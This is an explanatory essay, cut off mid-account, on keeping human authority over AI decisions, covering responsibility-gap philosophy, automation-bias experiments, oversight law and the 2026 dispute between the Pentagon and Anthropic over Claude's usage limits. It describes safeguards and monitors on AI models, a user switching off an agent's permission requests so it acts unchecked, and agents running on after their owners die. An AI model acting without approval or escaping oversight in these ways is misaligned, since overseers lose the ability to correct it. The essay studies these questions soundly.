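# Human authority over AI decisions under pressure from states and from unsupervised tools

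## The question, the argument and the basic terms

Human authority over AI decisions means a person's effective power to make, change or stop a decision in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes part. Armies, courts, government offices, companies and private people all use such systems, and each has to settle which decisions people should make, and which people should make them. Philosophers have argued about this for more than twenty years. A newer worry is whether people can keep this power once someone presses them to give it up, or once giving it up becomes the easier choice.

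Suppose a defence ministry buys an AI model from a company whose contract forbids two uses. The ministry orders the company to drop both restrictions by Friday, and threatens to cancel the contract and shut the company out of other government work if it refuses. Now suppose a bookkeeper installs an AI program on her laptop and gives it her passwords. Its requests for permission annoy her, so after a week she switches them off, and the program pays invoices and answers letters without asking.

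In both cases a person or a public body loses power over a decision. If the company gives in, it can no longer prevent uses of its model that it had ruled out, and the legislature that might have settled the matter never considered it. The bookkeeper no longer decides which invoices to pay, although nobody took that power from her and she formally still has it. The ministry used coercion, which is pressure backed by a penalty such as loss of contracts, legal sanction or exclusion from a market. The bookkeeper's case is one small part of diffuse adoption, the spread of AI tools through many separate choices by users and staff, with no body making an overall decision.

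### Terms

A consequential decision is one that can deprive someone of life, liberty, money, work, housing, care or public services, or that commits a government to a course of action. Refusing a disability benefit and approving an air strike are both consequential decisions, but sorting an inbox rarely is.

Authority over such a decision differs from oversight of it. Human oversight means the arrangements people use to watch, check and correct an AI system, and these can exist on paper without giving anyone authority. A caseworker may sign off every output of a scoring program without being able to reject any. She has authority only if she has information, time, competence, the power to stop the decision, and the freedom to refuse without punishment. Even then, she may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong.

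A system with a person in the loop acts only after that person approves. A system with a person on the loop acts unless that person intervenes, so it carries on when nobody is paying attention. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person, so it has at most a person on the loop.

Many of the systems now in dispute run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of its input. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using software, accounts or the internet. The bookkeeper's program is an agent, and it is also an ungoverned tool because no organisation or regulator has approved it, set its permissions or kept a record of its actions.

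### Who can hold authority

Authority over an AI system's decisions can belong to the person operating the system, the company supplying it, or the public bodies that make the rules. An operator can approve or overrule a decision, or switch the system off. The supplier's limits are the uses of its model that it forbids by contract or trains the model to refuse. Legislatures, courts and regulators decide what operators and suppliers may do.

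These parties can want different things. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the mild example of a self-driving car that should follow all the traffic rules set by the public authority, but possibly not a driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. The driver loses some power, but few people would object. The ministry's case is harder. Voters can indirectly dismiss the officials who run a ministry, but not a company's managers. Yet a ministry that buys a model is a customer as well as an arm of the state, and no legislature or court reviews its threat to cancel a contract.

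Democratic accountability is a better test of which party should prevail than whether a party is human, since all of them are. Under this test, whoever decides must answer to voters, legislatures or courts that can find out what happened and change the decision.

### The argument

The case for human authority under both kinds of pressure runs in five steps.

1. A grave decision needs someone whom others can ask for reasons and can sanction.
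2. An AI system cannot fill that role.
3. So a person must have real power over the decision, under rules that accountable bodies set.
4. Power that lapses when a strong party objects, or when people stop using it, is not real.
5. So human authority must hold under both coercion and diffuse adoption.

The third step does not follow from the first two alone. An office could name an official to take the blame for whatever the machine does, so that there would be someone to question and punish. To rule this out, the argument needs the further principle that it is unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control. The demand for accountable rule-makers also needs a separate argument, because a person can have full power over a decision and answer to nobody.

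### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) begins *The responsibility gap* with the control principle. On his account, calling someone responsible means either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may rightly resent, thank, blame or praise her. In both senses, she must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among alternatives. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by specifying how the machine will behave. The user is responsible if a candle burns a house down in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

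Machines that learn do not fit this division. One of Matthias's cases is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its makers tuned it to miss very few cancers, which meant more false alarms. A healthy patient then receives a diagnosis of cancer. The programmer did the best he could and everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, so it is unclear whom the patient should blame.

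Matthias traces how developers lose control over their systems with each successive technique. A programmer who writes every line of code can inspect and correct all of it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its developers can only test it and watch how it behaves. If it keeps learning in use, earlier tests no longer show how it will behave. Finally, an agent acts where its developer cannot see it. The responsibility gap arises because nobody then has enough control to be justly held responsible.

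The philosopher who named the gap does not conclude that people must take back control. He calls having an expert check each diagnosis the trivial solution, and it defeats the purpose of a machine built for places with no expert. Supervision also fails where the machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow, and he does not think societies will give up such machines. His account is therefore a problem for the third step, because with some systems people cannot have real power over each individual decision.

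Recent writers find the obstacle larger with agents. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), no user, developer, deployer or third party has complete control of what an agent does, because its behaviour depends on the supplier's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own text, and the output of tools and other agents. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that accountability is impossible for collectives of people and agents under formally specified conditions. If the proof is sound, the five-step argument would imply keeping agents away from grave decisions in any workplace that meets those conditions, but the proof does not show how many real workplaces do.

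### Tracking and tracing

Another way around the obstacle is to place human control somewhere other than at the moment of action, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do. They start from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners had agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but engineers and officials had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. They argue that having a person in the loop cannot be enough, because someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence anything.

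Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own. They extend this account from a single mind to a whole system of people and machines, and derive two necessary conditions.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the relevant facts around it. The condition is expressed in "if it were" statements, after Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A targeting system tracks the presence of children only if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. A good record does not prove that a system meets this condition. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it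 was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for it, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The condition is not met, because no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for its effects.

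On this account a person need not approve every attack. A commander could in principle keep control by deciding beforehand where and when a weapon may operate, provided she really understands the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders have this understanding under present conditions. The account answers Matthias in part, because people can keep power over a class of decisions even when they cannot control each one. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under control and is guilty. Tracking also does not settle whose reasons should count. They may be those of operators, designers, programmers or legislators, and a ministry and a supplier in conflict are fighting over whose should.

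### Answering without control

Maximilian Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a gap. He begins with a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. We would think the driver callous if he shrugged and called it bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener generalises that people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if they were not at fault and did not foresee it.

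Kiener then considers a vehicle with no driver. Carol writes software that speeds the vehicle up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. On a foggy day the two combine and the vehicle crashes. Neither contribution would have been enough alone, but both people had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for this one, as must any testers, regulators, interface designers and consultants who played a part. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance. It creates a dilemma because nobody can in practice hold all these people to account, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

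If Kiener is right, the first step of the argument is much weaker, since there will usually be plenty of people to ask for reasons even if none of them could have stopped the machine. His view weakens the demand for sanctions less. He leaves open whether anyone is to blame until the answers reveal a fault, though he doubts that a society with a fair practice of answering would need much more. That doubt is hard to accept for consequential decisions. A family that has lost its housing because of a wrong score wants the decision changed, and an explanation from someone who can't change it is of little use to them. Kiener's dilemma also gives a reason for the third step. He suggests that people can ease the dilemma by taking responsibility openly, which makes it fair to turn to them, and a person who takes responsibility in advance would be reckless not to ask for power over the outcome.

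Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, raises a different objection to the first step. He argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they let people embrace some of them. If he is right, the demand for an answerable person has exceptions, and a defender of the argument would have to show that a given grave decision is not one of them.

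### Whether a machine could answer

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can fill the role. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sorts them into those who hold that a system with sufficiently complex functional organisation could in principle be a moral agent, and those who deny that current systems are moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding, intentionality or the ability to act for reasons. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, defends the second view for language models, arguing that moral responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments and owns its actions. On his account, a language model maps inputs to probable outputs, any meaning in those outputs comes from elsewhere, and the random draw among likely words is no more a choice than a throw of dice.

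Keshet relies on a more demanding idea of agency than the account behind tracking and tracing does. If responsibility depends partly on whether a process responds to reasons, a machine might one day meet that condition. It would still have to recognize that others may rightly blame it for its actions.

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, set aside metaphysics and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer when it is useful and can split up. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies, until it causes some harm. Maritime law faced a similar problem with distant or hidden shipowners, and let courts arrest and sell the ship. By analogy, a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

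This would provide a sanction, and perhaps compensation, where there would otherwise be neither, but it would not explain the decision. A claimant who wins the price of a ship does not learn why it rammed the pier, and when the decision is a prison sentence or an air strike, reasons are a large part of what people are owed. The proposal is better suited to AI agents without owners than to cases where a ministry or a court has chosen to use an agent.

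### Two pressures in one argument

The last two steps owe more to recent politics than to philosophy. Celeste Oda (2026), in *The Anthropic Dilemma*, a white paper from February that she enlarged in May, states them together. Her starting point is the dispute in which the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The May edition adds agents that people install for themselves. Oda regards a supplier's safeguards as infrastructure, comparable to a building code, and holds that the way they change matters as much as the result. A user who gives a persistent agent access to passwords and messages is, in her words, "making a governance decision", because the consequences can reach far beyond that user. She proposes five principles:

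- Proportionality: the riskier the use, the stricter the oversight.
- Deliberative process: changes to safeguards go through legal review, independent oversight and consultation, and leave a record.
- Transparency and reviewability: the public can see the legal authority and the procedure behind a change, without operational details.
- Human authorisation in lethal contexts: a person must authorise a decision to kill.
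- Norm stewardship: leading AI nations bear special responsibility for the international norms that their choices create.

Oda is an independent researcher, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. It includes a first-person passage, generated by Claude at her request, that endorses her conclusion and disclaims the accountability that grave decisions need. Oda presents the passage as a philosophical artefact. It has no value as testimony, because a language model can produce a fluent endorsement of a view in a document it is helping to write, and Claude's maker is a party to the dispute. The paper is good evidence of what people argue, but it proves nothing about the events it recounts.

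Her comparison with building codes also overlooks that public authorities enact those codes, whereas a company writes its own limits. The American government objected precisely to a company dictating how an army fights. For the same reason, the fourth step needs the qualification that power is unreal if a threat can end it outside the procedures that are supposed to govern it. A judge still has power even though an appeal court can overturn the judge's rulings.

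When a state coerces a supplier, this need not leave a responsibility gap. Fischer and Ravizza count coercive threats among the things that excuse a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recall the philosophers' case of Jim, whom a captain forces to choose one prisoner to be shot, because otherwise all of them will die. Responsibility in that case traces back to the captain. A state that coerces a supplier likewise takes on the responsibility, and the pressing question becomes whether a court or legislature can hold the state accountable.

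No one directs diffuse adoption. Oda says that her principles apply to it "with equal force", but it is odd to ask a bookkeeper with a laptop to deliberate with many parties. Her more practical advice is to match an agent's access to the maturity of the controls around it. Competition complicates the objection that the bookkeeper has lost nothing because she can switch the permission requests back on whenever she likes. In a speech published by the University of Oxford (2026), the speaker describes a dilemma between losing autonomy and losing agency, and expects everyone to use more and more AI to stay competitive. The computer scientist David Duvenaud calls the society-wide version gradual disempowerment, and thinks it is a danger even if developers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he pictures citizens who live on a state payment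 and have to become something like full-time activists to improve it.

The bookkeeper's case is smaller and easier to check. An experiment could test whether she would still catch a bad payment after months of not looking.

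## What a human reviewer needs, and how often reviewers catch errors

If the program shows the bookkeeper only a payee and an amount, she cannot check the payment against the invoice, however careful she is. Anyone who reviews an AI system's decisions needs information, time, competence, the power to stop a decision, and freedom to refuse without punishment. An auditor can test each of these five conditions.

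| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Information | Take cases that the system got wrong, and check whether the reviewer had evidence in front of her that would have revealed the error. |
| Time | Divide the reviewer's hours by her cases, and compare the result with the time a colleague needs to decide such a case unaided. |
| Competence | Slip cases with known answers into the queue, and count the errors she catches and the correct outputs she overturns. |
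| Power to stop | Find cases that she rejected, and check that the decision never took effect. |
| Freedom to refuse | Find out what happened to the pay, workload and careers of reviewers who often refused. |

### Oversight that exists only on paper

The operators of Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, could override its automatic safety system, but they lacked information. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a relief valve jammed open early on 28 March 1979 and cooling water drained away. The automatic system received readings of the water level in the steam generator tank, but the control room didn't display them. The operators instead inferred the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing, so they shut off the emergency pumps that the system had started, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

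If a benefits office sends a reviewer 240 scored files in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has two minutes for each. The office fails the time test if a colleague would need twenty minutes to decide such a file from scratch. The same calculation applies to an officer who approves targets or a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands.

Police in London were free to disregard the matches that a live facial recognition system proposed, but they lacked the competence to judge them reliably. They judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to research by Fussey and Murray cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green also describes reviewers who become involved too late to prevent harm. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, but they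 have to know about this right and invoke it after a decision has harmed them, and any remedy can be slow.

Reviewers can lack the freedom to refuse even when nobody has threatened them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, interviewed 13 professionals from personnel departments and banks, who saw themselves as representing their employers and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. An auditor checking whether such a firm punishes refusals might find that nobody had refused.

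An auditor learns more from slipping in cases with known answers than from the other four tests, because this measures what reviewers do rather than what their employer provides. A reviewer with full files, ample time and a tolerant manager may still accept wrong outputs because of automation bias.

### Attention, knowledge and distrust

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how soon people stop noticing a machine's failures. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about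 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the variable one.

When monitoring was their only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. Divided attention therefore seems to cause much of the problem, and the bookkeeper, who has other work to do, is worse placed to catch errors. An employer who adds "check the AI's output" to a full job description should expect checking to be the first task done less well.

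*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who understand AI are less easily misled by it. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, each judged ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured image. Except in a control condition, they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, correct or incorrect at random, and could change their answers. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a little more background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had got none right.

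A switch is not always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes correct. The lower rate among knowledgeable people shows that they relied on the machine less, but not that they judged it better. Some may also have judged it better, because among people who had done badly during practice, the accuracy of switches after AI advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% with more background in AI. The participants were members of the public looking at pictures, and Horowitz and Kahn's claim that soldiers would respond the same way is an assumption.

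Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. Gaudeul and colleagues, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, designed an experiment to study this. They had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then used the results to train models to recommend whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models used neither. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair model, and a third had advice from a generic model. Their pay depended on how the people they chose had performed.

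Professionals with the generic model followed it as often as their colleagues followed the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Neither group followed its model much. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still changed who got the job or the loan. Professionals who decided alone had tended to favour women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men.

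Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is good. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the model's advice. People who ignored most of the useful advice still absorbed enough of the bias to reverse their preference, so their aversion did not protect the applicants. In the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment probably overstates the models' accuracy, because they were trained on data from the same 528 people whose performance they then predicted. That weakens the finding about lost earnings more than the finding about bias.

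### Advice from language models

A language model gives advice in fluent sentences and can answer follow-up questions, which might make its errors easier to question or easier to believe. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for accepting an AI system's answer in place of one's own reasoning. In three experiments, with more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants solved puzzles with an assistant that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. They did much worse when the assistant was faulty, and using it raised their confidence even after errors. Participants who trusted AI more surrendered more. A time limit lowered accuracy generally but did not remove the pattern.

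The third experiment tested a remedy by giving half of its 450 participants immediate feedback on each answer and the chance to earn a 20-cent bonus. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that the share of faulty advice people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Because the same participants got both the feedback and the bonus offer, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Few offices could provide such immediate feedback. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a benefit usually never finds out, or may find out only when the claimant wins an appeal months later. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback.

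Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

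Training in AI does not remove the problem either. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave AI-trained doctors erroneous advice from a language model that they were free not to consult. Their accuracy was 14 percentage points lower than the comparison group's, according to a talk abstract from KAUST, a Saudi university, *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026). The talk abstract says the comparison group had no assistance, but the trial's own abstract says they had error-free AI advice. If the trial's abstract is right, part of the gap exists because good advice helped the comparison group, and bad advice lowered accuracy by less than 14 points.

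According to the same talk abstract, a structured course in AI literacy raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Whether this very large gain can be attributed to the course depends on what the researchers compared. In another trial from Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all 60 doctors took the training first, so the design can show how much a model helps trained doctors but can't measure the effect of the training itself.

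Some results on oversight are more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score when deciding which families to investigate. Green cites an evaluation which found that they overrode many of the score's errors. He also cites experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors simply adopted a chatbot's assessments in a trial with real patients. If they had, their clinical notes should have differed from those of doctors without the chatbot. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnosis, treatment plans or three other areas. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a doctor who copies a correct assessment can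 write the same note as one who reaches it alone. The comparison also does not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the doctors caught.

The child welfare staff could form an independent view of the case because they had the allegation as well as the score. People who commit to an answer first also have a view of their own to compare with the machine's. People defer more as an output becomes harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education. Reviewers probably benefit more from having independent evidence, and a reason to look at it before they see the machine's output, than from a general warning that AI makes mistakes.

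### When review adds errors

Reviewers also overturn correct outputs. In an example with invented numbers, a system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which leaves 70. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct outputs, which adds 45. The office is paying for a review that raises the number of errors from 100 to 115.

Review improves accuracy only if

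error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs wrongly overturned.

Here the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.045. Dividing by the error rate of 0.1 gives 0.45, so she must catch more than 45% of the errors to do any good. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rejected 42% of faulty advice when they had bonuses and feedback. That rate would not quite be enough in this office.

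The rule becomes stricter as machines improve. If the system erred in 5% of cases, the same reviewer would have to catch more than 95% of its errors. At an error rate of 1%, she would help only if she caught nearly every error and wrongly overturned fewer than about one in a hundred correct outputs.

An office can improve these results by choosing which cases the reviewer sees. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors fall among the 200 cases where the system's confidence is lowest, and she reviews only those. With the same skill she applied to all 1,000 cases, she corrects 24 errors and introduces 6, so the total falls from 100 to 82 instead of rising.

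The calculation assumes that each case has only two possible outcomes, so overturning a wrong output always corrects it. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error the reviewer lets stand does twice as much harm as one she introduces, she needs to catch only 22.5% of the wrong outputs. An office therefore has to decide how harmful each kind of error is before it can tell whether its reviewers help.

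### Green's case against oversight rules

Legislators have mostly assumed that reviewers help. Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, but an agency can avoid these restrictions by having someone rubber-stamp each output. Others require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the machine. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it.

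He argues first that the evidence does not support such policies. American judges, for example, often overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm to its overseers does not reliably help, and in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Telling people to verify the output does not eliminate automation bias. This matters for the EU's AI Act because Article 14, its oversight rule, names that bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that provision.

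Green's second argument is that oversight rules make bad systems look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided that its score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to consult it if it may change none. The court was uneasy about the program's errors and about due process, and Green thinks it should have examined those problems instead of trusting judges to contain them.

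The rules also shift blame downwards. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "a horrible investigation" but admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but told critics that it was only a second opinion that staff would review. Such arrangements let managers take credit for a system's successes and blame their staff for its failures.

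Green would have legislators regulate whether agencies can adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision it would be used for, and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police.

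His survey of the evidence may be too pessimistic about what reviewers could achieve with better arrangements, which he calls an open empirical question. But part of his argument doesn't depend on how often reviewers succeed. Even a perfect reviewer would only make an unjust surveillance program run more smoothly, which would make it harder for critics to stop. His remedy is weak for a different reason, because it needs an agency that decides to adopt a system and a public body willing to refuse it. When employees adopt AI tools individually, nobody writes the justification, and a government in a hurry may cut the review short.

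### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has limited control over an automated system but bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation and the people who built it.

The operators at Three Mile Island are her first example. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it mainly on human error. The presidential commission found problems throughout the plant's management and design, but it also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves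 in a way that saved time and money.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The company had put a safety driver at the wheel to watch the car's systems and take over in an emergency, and Elish notes that the driver faced possible criminal charges. The car usually worked, and the driver had nothing to do for long stretches. People in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment did well when monitoring was their only task, but their sessions lasted half an hour, far less than a working shift.

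Elish describes how people fill Matthias's responsibility gap by blaming the person closest to the failure. If she is right, the five conditions are a test of fairness as well as safety. An employer who gives a reviewer two minutes per file has no right to blame her for missing an error that would have taken twenty to find. Still, Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, and a reviewer who worked under all five conditions but did not bother to look would deserve blame.

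### Should an accurate machine simply decide?

The same evidence supports an objection to human authority itself. If reviewers often make a good system worse, perhaps an accurate machine should decide alone. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would mostly have earned more by following the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial with written cases in which access to OpenAI's language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. One journalist said after the Three Mile Island accident that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

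Green accepts part of this. He thinks governments should rely primarily on an algorithm when the decision needs little individual judgement and the algorithm has passed rigorous and transparent tests. In such cases, he thinks too much human involvement could lower the quality of decisions. He would leave the decision entirely to people when it needs much judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy.

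Defenders of human authority can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy, because someone must be able to give reasons, correct the rules and take the blame. The need to correct the rules is the strongest of these arguments, and the Joint Research Centre's own models illustrate it. The generic hiring model was right in 91.3% of cases, and the fair one, which left out gender and nationality, in 84.5%. An employer who always chose the more accurate model would have chosen the one that discriminates. Whether fairness is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the system should aim for, which can't be settled by measuring how accurate it is. People also have to keep checking a sample of its decisions against independent evidence, because a system that was accurate last year may not be accurate after the population or the law has changed.

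The need to give reasons is a weaker argument for human approval than it first appears, because someone in the office must know the rule and the evidence but need not have approved the decision. A reviewer who has only approved a score cannot explain the decision to the family that loses its housing, and an explanation generated by the system may have little to do with how it reached the result.

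Much the same holds for blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adopts the tracing condition and treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interfaces second. For a scoring program, the agency head who chose it is more likely to meet that condition than the clerk who clicks "approve". Adding a clerk only to have someone to blame would deliberately create a moral crumple zone.

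So the reply gives people good reason to keep authority over accurate machines, but for many decisions they can exercise it by setting the rules, auditing the results and hearing appeals. This works only if mistakes can still be corrected. An appeal can restore a benefit, but it can't help someone killed in an air strike. For such decisions, case-by-case approval is still worthwhile even if the reviewer catches few errors, because killing the wrong person does far more harm than calling off a strike by mistake.

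## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic would not let the American military delegate decisions to kill to its Claude models or use them for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the government demanded that the company drop both limits. When Anthropic refused, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, tried to exclude it from government work and a good deal of private business. (The Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on these penalties.

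Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Neither side disputes them, except where she noted otherwise.

### Claude under a government policy

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

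Anthropic restrains the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon's version had lighter restraints. Its monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The policy always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but only by contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

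Officials did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the department's digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department identified no supply chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced that the company was such a risk.

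### From a contract clause to an ultimatum

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

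Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. Amodei wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake might be. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A more reliable model could resolve his objection about weapons, but it would not close the gaps in the law that are partly behind his objection about surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

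Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

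Judge Lin later pointed out that these threats rest on opposite views of the company, one that it is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to it. Both could still serve as pressure, because carrying out either one would have freed the department from the restrictions.

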